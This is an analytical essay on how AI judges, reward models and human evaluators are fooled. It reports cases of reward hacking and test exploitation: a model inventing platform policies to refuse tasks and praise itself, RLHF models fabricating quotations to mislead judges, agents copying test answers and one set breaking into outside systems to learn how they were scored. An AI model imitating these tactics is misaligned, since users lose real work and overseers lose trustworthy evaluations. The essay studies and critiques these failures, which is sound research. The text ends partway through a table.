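A judge can be fooled even when it has a reference answer to compare against. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this by accident while training a model by reinforcement learning. Their judge compared each answer with a reference and rewarded a match. Partway through training, the model's answers shrank to under 30 tokens (word fragments). The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked correct.

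The researchers then tested various judges with ten such replies, using five sets of questions that ranged from school arithmetic to general science. Four replies were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the others were openings in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any reply and question set |
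|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. On 500 real answers, Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human markers about as well as GPT-4o did (Cohen's kappa of 0.88 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An evaluator who tested Qwen only on such answers would have missed that it marked two thirds of empty answers as correct.

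Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5 72B's average rate of accepting wrong answers to 50.9% but raised the 7B version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference, usually worked much better. On GSM8K, the 72B model's rate fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a capable judge that sees the question starts solving it, reaches the reference answer, and attributes its own answer to the reply. Results on the two sets of general questions were mixed. The 72B model's rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on Multi-subject RLVR, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. Judges also often need to see a general question to interpret the answer.

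Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem with more training. They took 20,000 written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each (typically "To solve the problem, we need to find..."), and labelled them all wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary marked answers and trained Qwen2.5 7B on the combined set to get Master-RM. Its agreement with human markers was 0.90, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. Training the same base model on only the ordinary answers brought the average false-positive rate down to 1.1%, so most of the average improvement came from training the model to mark at all. The truncated solutions mattered more in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. None of the ten test replies was in the training data, though a determined attacker could look for others.

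### When a reference answer works

Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) got a much more encouraging result in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*. Two models answered MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two sets of difficult academic questions, without seeing the multiple-choice options. The models also wrote manipulated versions of their answers. One was padded, another hedged between several answers when the model was unsure, and a third gave the right answer early and contradicted it later. Four judges compared each version with the reference answer.

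The manipulated answers usually scored lower than the plain ones. The main exception was the smallest judge, Gemma 2 2B, which gave inflated scores on GPQA Diamond and sometimes accepted every answer. Judges that had to mark answers either right or wrong were stricter than those that could give partial credit.

A reference answer makes judging easier because the judge no longer needs to know the subject. It can mark a physics answer by finding one short statement in the reply and checking it against the reference, without doing the physics itself. The reply's length and confidence then have little effect on the verdict, and a second, conflicting answer gives the judge a reason to reject the reply.

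However, some of the drop in scores may have come from the attacks rather than from the judges' resistance. In one example, the plain answer states that the wavelengths in a lithium ion's spectrum are one-ninth of those in hydrogen's. The hedged version says only that they are shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number". This omits the answer, so even an easily fooled judge might mark it down. The attacks were also fixed prompts that did not adapt to the judge.

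The two studies are compatible because Khatore and colleagues' judges had an answer to compare with the reference, while Zhao and colleagues' judges had none. A judge can be good at spotting answers that differ from the reference and still fail when it is given no answer. Anyone relying on this method should test it with blank replies as well as bad ones.

### Papers about experiments that never happened

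New research has no reference answer to check it against. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng et al., 2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers with invented data and no experiments. GPT-5 used one of five strategies (such as claiming extraordinary improvements, choosing flattering comparisons or hiding a gap in a proof) or all five together. Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged their scores.

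They set two pass marks using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a major conference. The stricter one was meant to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. The looser one was set where a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by human reviewers. Papers with extraordinary claims did best, passing 67.0% of the time at the strict mark and 82.0% at the loose one. Papers using the weakest strategy, flattering comparisons, still passed 32.0% of the time at the strict mark, about as often as real submissions.

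The reviewers sometimes noticed a problem and passed the paper anyway. Depending on the strategy, o3 raised an integrity concern in 26% to 51% of papers, then gave a passing score to between a quarter and a half of those. On a mixture of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, explicitly asking for a fabrication check raised the share of papers with at least one concern from 57.3% to 86.0%. But the share accepted at the strict mark also rose, from 28.0% to 44.0%, though some of the newly accepted papers may have been real. With that request, o3 flagged 81.6% of the fabricated papers but also 44.9% of the real ones, and the other two reviewers did no better than chance.

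The reviewers could read only the paper, not run code or inspect data. People with the same limits might also miss invented results, and the study had no human reviewers for comparison. More recent work suggests that tools help when they supply information the model lacks. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in recent preprints. A reviewer that looked up the cited papers was better at catching citation errors in astrophysics but not in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that model reviewers without such help missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not seen.

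Some real authors have gone beyond persuasion by hiding instructions to the reviewer in their manuscripts. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such instructions can push a model's review towards unjustified praise, much as the null model's fake task did.

### Biases that nobody aims for

A judge can also pass bad answers when nobody is trying to fool it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges to label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence in the instructions. That sentence said that low scores would get the tested model retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users.

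The largest change came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe when the instructions were neutral and 23.3% when they said a good score meant release. A search of its written reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient or didn't change, so that count slightly overstates the pattern. The effect was less consistent on openly harmful responses, and in a few cases the judges became stricter.

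Judges' scores also depend on language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Average scores differed by about half a point on a five-point scale, and languages with less text on the web, such as Hindi and Hebrew, tended to score higher than English or French. The judges may be more generous when they are less certain, but uncertainty explained only part of the difference.

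The usual check on a judge is whether it picks the better of two answers. This can't detect the problem, because if both Ukrainian answers gain the same number of points, the better one still wins. One reward model (a model trained to output a score instead of text) picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

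### Attack, habit or accident

Researchers wrote the null model's reply, so its 86.5% score is evidence only about the judge. The "model" has no abilities, and in the pass-rate formula its whole score comes from false positives. The fabricated papers are also mostly evidence about the reviewers, though they show that GPT-5 can write a convincing fake when told to.

A habit learned in training reveals something about the model, because the model carries it from one test to the next. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to earn high scores from a judge that reasoned before scoring. They checked its progress with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b. The scores rose slowly for several hundred steps, then sharply.

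The model tricked the judge by refusing requests and then praising its own refusals. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, for example, it refused, citing a "platform policy". It then wrote a line marking the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. All of the 100 or so outputs the researchers read followed this pattern. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the refusals high scores.

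The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the small model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. This is evidence that the model will refuse when asked for an essay, and a user would get the same refusal. It isn't evidence that the model writes well. It also doesn't show that the model understands judges, since more than a thousand rounds of trial and error could have found the trick without that understanding.

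An accidental bias is weaker evidence of capability because it depends on features of a model's answers, such as length or language, that may have nothing to do with their quality. If two models are equally able but one writes longer answers, a Llama judge might rank that one higher while a Claude judge ranks the other higher. Leniency can also look like favouritism. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) attributes model reviewers' apparent preference for model-written papers largely to their general leniency towards weak work.

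Training can teach a model to repeat whatever a judge happened to reward. When Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length, the models that fell furthest were open models trained on preferences between answers. This is consistent with those models having learned to write at length because it scored well, although we can't tell from the win rates alone whether anyone intended it.

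## How do wrong answers win over human judges?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human approval, and one robot learned to fool the people watching it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the training method. A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the robot practises whatever the reward model scores highly. Teaching a robot to do a backflip this way took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time.

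OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object on screen. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the judges estimate depth.

Trial and error can produce this trick without the robot understanding anything about the judges, as with the small model that learned to praise its own refusals. Presumably some of the robot's early movements happened to look like a grasp from the camera's angle, and the judges preferred those clips. They would have rejected the fake grasp if they had seen it from the side.

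### Training a language model on approval

Developers train language models in much the same way, except that people compare or rate written answers instead of clips. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

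One task was question answering on the QuALITY dataset. Each question was about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The other task was programming on the APPS benchmark, where a program counts as correct only if it passes every test for the problem (34 on average).

For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. The judges typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one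 person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

Hired judges then evaluated the work of each model before and after training. For question answering, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of a model they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

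| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of work approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong work approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row is the false positive rate on only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

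The first two rows show where the extra approval came from. Judges approve both right and wrong answers, and they err when they accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. If the model's accuracy is constant, the increase in accepted wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and judge error. For programming that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14.3 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for about 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the other reward model they account for 10.8 points, more than the whole increase, so the judges must also have rejected more right answers.

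The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the original model's. They used the full three minutes on questions for both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the results column, making more errors after the model was trained.

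### What the trained models did

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training. Its early inventions were often irrelevant or made no sense, and judges noticed, but training made them more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. In other cases, the trained model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to catch because a judge who looks them up will find them.

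The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. In one example, the untrained model switched from defending one answer to defending the other, so the judge could tell that something was wrong. The trained model chose the same wrong answer and defended it throughout. Its reasoning mistakes were also subtler, such as a faulty claim about cause and effect in an otherwise coherent argument.

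Training also changed wrong programs in a similar way. The untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote, while the trained model's often passed all three to five of the judge's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed its judge's first one. Its mistake was easy to find in a separate checking function, whereas the trained model had written nested loops that were hard to follow. Across the wrong programs, training led to fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow.

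Judges often looked for typical slips first, such as code that reads past the end of a list. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give every customer change. The untrained model's program checked the two previous customers even when there weren't two, and the judge saw this immediately. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no such slip. It passed all five tests the judge wrote, and the judge approved it.

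The training reward partly explains this. A model rewarded for passing the two simplest tests will learn to pass simple tests, which are mostly what the judges wrote. The reward may also not have penalised unreadable code, though nothing in it specifically favoured such code.

### Was this ordinary training?

Wen and colleagues present their result as a consequence of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), after reading the code and repeating some of the training.

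Their main objection is that neither the reward model nor the language model had the information needed to be right. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it. The language model received only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimated, using GPT-4o, that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. When they repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

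They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original set-up. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So missing information explains why the original model didn't become more accurate, but changing the model or prompts was enough to stop the reward hacking.

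Chandna and colleagues also report the other side's response that limited information was a deliberate part of the design, since real judges don't have time to check long texts either. That is a reasonable defence of a reward model that can't see the passage, but a weaker one of cutting the passage for the model being trained, which a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but the paper describes the whole procedure as common.

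The critique is limited too. Its new experiments cover only question answering with the Chatbot Arena reward, and they measure accuracy and reward without human judges. For programming, it points out that the original experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critique adds that it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the effect. It also accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and says that models have misled people in real products that developers optimised for users' ratings.

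The measurements of the human judges therefore remain valid. The judges could read the passage, and they approved 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers. The study doesn't establish that a competently run RLHF process would produce such a model. It is better evidence about what happens when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which might be common on tasks that are hard to check.

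### Persuasion, selection or haste

The time limit accounts for some of the errors. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and the judges had three. Panels of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key, so people can answer these questions when they have time to read. Haste may explain why the judges accepted over 40% of wrong answers from the untrained models, but it can't by itself explain the increase after the models were trained, because the time limit stayed the same. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so it is unknown how much of the increase would remain if judges had an hour per question.

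Judges' false positives rose mostly because the models were rewarded for approval, not because of reinforcement learning itself. When the researchers rewarded the models only for being correct in an additional experiment, accuracy improved and false positives rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On question answering, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing because it hadn't been rewarded for arguing well, and judges often answered that they weren't sure.

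It is less clear whether the models learned to persuade. The trained model could defend a wrong answer consistently and with believable evidence, which the earlier version couldn't. The effect also carried over from a reward model to real people, and from the two simplest tests to tests that judges made up on the spot. But the model never interacted with a judge or adapted to one. And if it usually hadn't seen the relevant part of the passage, it couldn't have known whether its answer was wrong. In that case, it had learned to support its guesses well, which is different from knowingly arguing against the truth.

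The researchers tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same kind of probe was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model. That model may have had no internal sign that its program was wrong, or the probe may just not work on a different model.

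### Judges who know more

More time helps only if the judge knows what to look for, so a layperson could study a wrong medical answer for an hour and still miss the mistake. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), members of the public couldn't tell doctors' medical answers from an AI system's. They rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

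Experts can also approve work that turns out to be weak. In an earlier experiment, expert reviewers had rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) went back to these ideas and recruited 43 researchers to carry them out, assigning the ideas at random. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises how the scores changed:

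| Measure | Change for the model's ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The model's ideas initially scored higher for effectiveness, at 6.00 against 4.83, but later scored lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, although that final difference could be due to chance. The first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, while the second group could read the results. The experiment also ruled out the possibility that the scores shifted because the researchers had changed the ideas while carrying them out.

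The model's ideas went through a selection process, although nobody had trained the model to fool these reviewers. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates, and ranked the rest in a tournament. Choosing the few that look most promising favours good ideas, but also ideas that look better than they are. That might explain why the model's ideas lost so much more than the experts' did, though the experiment didn't test this.

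A second opinion therefore helps most when it comes with new information, such as a side view of the robot's hand, time to read the passage, or the results of an experiment. (Other approaches give the judge a second model that criticises the work or argues the opposite case.)

### What Chatbot Arena measures

On Chatbot Arena, there is usually no answer key at all. Users ask whatever they like, then vote for one of two models' answers or declare a tie. The site, which has also gone by the names LMArena and Arena, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

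P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

Here β is a model's strength, and σ again turns a number into a probability. A model that beats strong opponents gets a higher β than one that beats weak opponents equally often. The score measures how often people prefer a model's answers. If voters like long answers with neat headings, a model that writes them gets a higher score whether or not its answers are correct.

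In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who work on the site, describe a correction called style control. It adds a term to the formula, much like the length correction for AlpacaEval:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

The value z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight that voters give it. For length, z is based on the difference divided by the combined length. A gap of 20 tokens gives about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The correction also covers the number of headings, lists and bold phrases, but length mattered most by far.

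After the correction, the smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone because newer models had become more expressive.

Style control can't fully separate style from quality, because the two often go together. An answer might be long because it explains each step of a calculation, and users may be right to prefer it. The correction would then take away credit the model deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say a randomised experiment would be better. Style control also corrects only for the features someone thought to count, so it wouldn't correct for a confident but false claim in a short answer.

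Citations are a clearer case, since someone can check whether a source supports the claim next to it. *Search Arena* (2025) checked this for models that search the web. Citations that supported the claim made users more likely to choose an answer (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost as large an effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users seem to have rewarded the appearance of evidence, as the judge of the open-access argument did.

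People don't always vote this way. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, found that voters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Length also had less influence there, with a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations and penalised citations that didn't match the reference list, though length still strongly affected their choices. The differences probably reflect both who votes and what they are asked to judge, so we can't infer much about one platform's false positives from another's.

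### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and promoted the high Chatbot Arena ranking of one of them, Maverick. The ranking belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which differed from the released version. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control. When Chatbot Arena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

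The site published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji. The site wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included "experimental". Meta told The Verge that it was trying out different versions, and denied a separate allegation that it had trained on test questions.

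Later statements made Meta's position harder to defend. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

People saw the experimental version's answers and preferred them, so its score accurately measured their preference. But the score did not predict how the released model would do, and inferring quality from preference was doubtful too. Style control moved the experimental version down by only three places, so the features it adjusts for explain little of the drop to 32nd. The rest might come from other kinds of style or from real differences between the versions. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because many models had nearly equal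 scores. When the released version was 32nd, an older Qwen model ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and few people would have taken that order as a ranking of ability.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that the problem went beyond one entry. They counted 27 private versions Meta had tested on the site before the Llama 4 release, and objected that companies could publish the best result and withhold the others. Even if all the versions were equally good, one would come out on top by luck. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of the 27 would be about 10 points too high on average.

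Arena replied that this effect is small, around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. It also rejected a claim that training on the site's data could improve performance by up to 112%. That figure came from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of questions judged by a model, where the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Both sides had a stake in the argument, since several critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

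Arena's objection about luck seems right, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. New votes correct a score that was too high by chance, but they don't correct for a developer choosing, from 27 versions, the one whose style voters like best, because new voters will probably like that style too. Arena considers this choice a benefit, since it helps developers find their best model. That depends on whether the voters' favourite is also the most accurate or useful version, which the votes don't measure.

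Arena has since changed its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that gets a score before release to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical to the tested one, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ. Pre-release scores count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several versions privately.

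## Is a success won by exploitation evidence of capability?

When an agent passes a test through a loophole, whoever runs the test has to decide what the pass shows. It can be seen as a failure of the evaluation, as evidence of capability, or as either one depending on the claim it is used to support.

### The evaluation has failed

Educational testing had terms for this problem long before language models. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a score can mislead. The test may leave out part of the ability, as a driving test on empty roads does, or scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the ability, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance.

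Irrelevant variance can lower a score or raise it. A history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers a lower mark than their knowledge of history deserves. Messick calls irrelevant variance that raises a score "construct-irrelevant easiness". A clue in the format of a question may let some people answer correctly without the relevant knowledge. Someone may also already know the material, like a musician who takes a sight-reading test and gets a piece she has practised. These two cases match CAISI's two kinds of cheating quite well. The readable test file in the sorting example is a clue in the format, and the hacking walkthrough that GPT-5 downloaded is like the piece the musician has practised.

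Psychologists call skill at using such clues test-wiseness. *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (Nguyen, 2003) quotes an influential 1965 definition by Millman, Bishop and Ebel, who describe it as a person's capacity to use the features of a test, or of the testing situation, to get a high score. They add that it is "logically independent of the examinee's knowledge of the subject matter". For example, a test-wise student who knows no biology might pick the longest option because examiners tend to word the correct one more carefully. On this account, test-wiseness matters mainly when questions are badly written, and the remedy is to write better ones, with options of equal length and the right answer in a random position.

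An agent that passes a sorting test by hard-coding three sorted lists has given little evidence that it can write a sorting function. A pass is informative only because models that can do the task pass more often than models that can't, and a loophole open to both removes much of that difference. A customer who buys a coding agent because of its score needs it to write working software, not to find answers in test files. Crediting the pass would also distort comparisons, since a model that cheated would rank above one that programs equally well but didn't cheat.

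Strictly speaking, the failure is in the conclusion drawn from the score. Messick holds that validity is a property of what a score means, not of the test itself. The three-list sorting test gives useful evidence of an agent's sorting ability when the agent cannot open the test file, but almost none when the agent has copied the answers from it.

Messick also admits that deciding what counts as irrelevant is "tricky and contentious". Skill at communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. So anyone who dismisses an exploit as irrelevant has to say what the test was measuring, and a broad enough construct might include the exploit.

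### The exploit is a capability

If an evaluation is meant to measure general problem-solving, exploiting a loophole also takes that skill, because the model has to notice that the check is simpler than the task, work out what would satisfy it, and build that. Many working programmers probably couldn't have built the fake kernel that o3 submitted to METR without looking things up. Hamin and Edelman expect that models may find new ways to cheat as they become better problem-solvers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

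Some psychologists likewise treat test-wiseness as a skill, not just as a by-product of bad questions. Nguyen traces this view to Thorndike, who wrote in 1951 of people's "sagacity" about the tricks of taking tests. Green and Stewart argued in 1984 that test-wiseness develops naturally from general mental ability combined with practice. There is also some evidence that it lasts. In *Longitudinal Studies of Test-Wiseness* (1974), Crehan, Slakter and Koehler tested 539 school pupils twice, two years apart, and found it to be a stable characteristic.

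Test-wiseness is also less separate from subject knowledge than the 1965 definition implies. Nguyen points out that the same researchers' list of test-wise strategies includes ruling out options one knows to be wrong. A student needs some knowledge of the subject to do that.

Language models do much the same. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25%.

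The models' written explanations suggest that their success on ARC drew partly on relevant knowledge, even though it looks like a case of irrelevant easiness. The researchers read 180 of these explanations. Some of the methods were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose the wrong option. Reconstructing a science question from four possible answers takes some knowledge of science, and arguably more ingenuity than answering it normally.

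These results call for caution because Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, and because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it really chose, although these explanations passed several checks. Some of the successes also clearly showed no knowledge of the subject being tested. One question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the options without the question, chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this method no longer worked.

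A pass won by exploitation can draw on the ability the test is meant to measure or on none of it, and we can't tell which from the pass alone.

### When fooling the judge is the task

In some tests, the goal is to fool the evaluator. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed the best known one to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to make the interrogator think he is the woman. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

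In Turing's imitation game, a wrong answer can be the skilful one. Turing considered the objection that perfect arithmetic would give the machine away, and replied that the machine would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the interrogator. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply, after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low and would be marked wrong on a mathematics benchmark.

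Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants recruited through the site Prolific. Each interrogator talked to a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human.

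Some of the language models received an extra prompt telling them to adopt the persona of a 19-year-old who was nerdy, introverted and not very knowledgeable, used some slang and never ended a sentence with a full stop. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators weren't just guessing.

| System | Persona prompt | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
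|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Turing's forecast requires interrogators to be wrong at least 30% of the time, and the results in the first four rows meet that threshold. Jones and Bergen used a tougher standard, that interrogators should do no better than chance, and only the two systems with the persona prompt met it. GPT-4.5 with the persona was chosen as the human more often than the real people it competed against. The test measures whether a model can pass for a person in a short chat, so these results are about as direct as evidence of that ability can be.

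Passing the Turing test is much weaker evidence of intelligence in general. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and mostly made small talk. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were more often about style than substance, and GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% with a prompt that told it to write short, casual messages and not to know too much. Jones and Bergen reply that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than an actual human. But if interrogators judge mainly by style, a better imitation of the style they expect could win even against a real person. ELIZA's 23% win rate also suggests this, since some interrogators chose it because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

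Persuasion tests work on a similar principle. A typical design asks people how far they agree with a claim, has a model argue with them, and asks again. The score is the change in their agreement, compared with the change among people who had no such conversation. If a model changes someone's mind with an invented statistic, that still counts toward the score, and anyone worried about large-scale manipulation would want it to. By this standard, the models that Wen and colleagues trained to win approval were improving at a real skill when hurried judges accepted more of their wrong answers.

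Even a persuasion test can have loopholes. If participants say they agree just to end the conversation, or if the model can edit the file that stores their answers, the score rises without any persuasion. When a test is meant to measure deception, some tricks that would otherwise be exploits become legitimate, but the others are still exploits.

### It depends on the claim

The third view nearly follows from Messick's point that validity belongs to interpretations. If a score can be valid for one interpretation and not for another, so can a single pass.

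*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-question tests designed to measure how well students use clues such as an unusually long correct option. The 39 new medical students who took them averaged about 65%. Using such clues is the skill these tests are meant to measure, but it would be a source of measurement error in an anatomy exam.

Several of the earlier cases look less paradoxical when described in this way:

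| What happened | Poor evidence that the model can | Better evidence that the model can |
|---|---|---|
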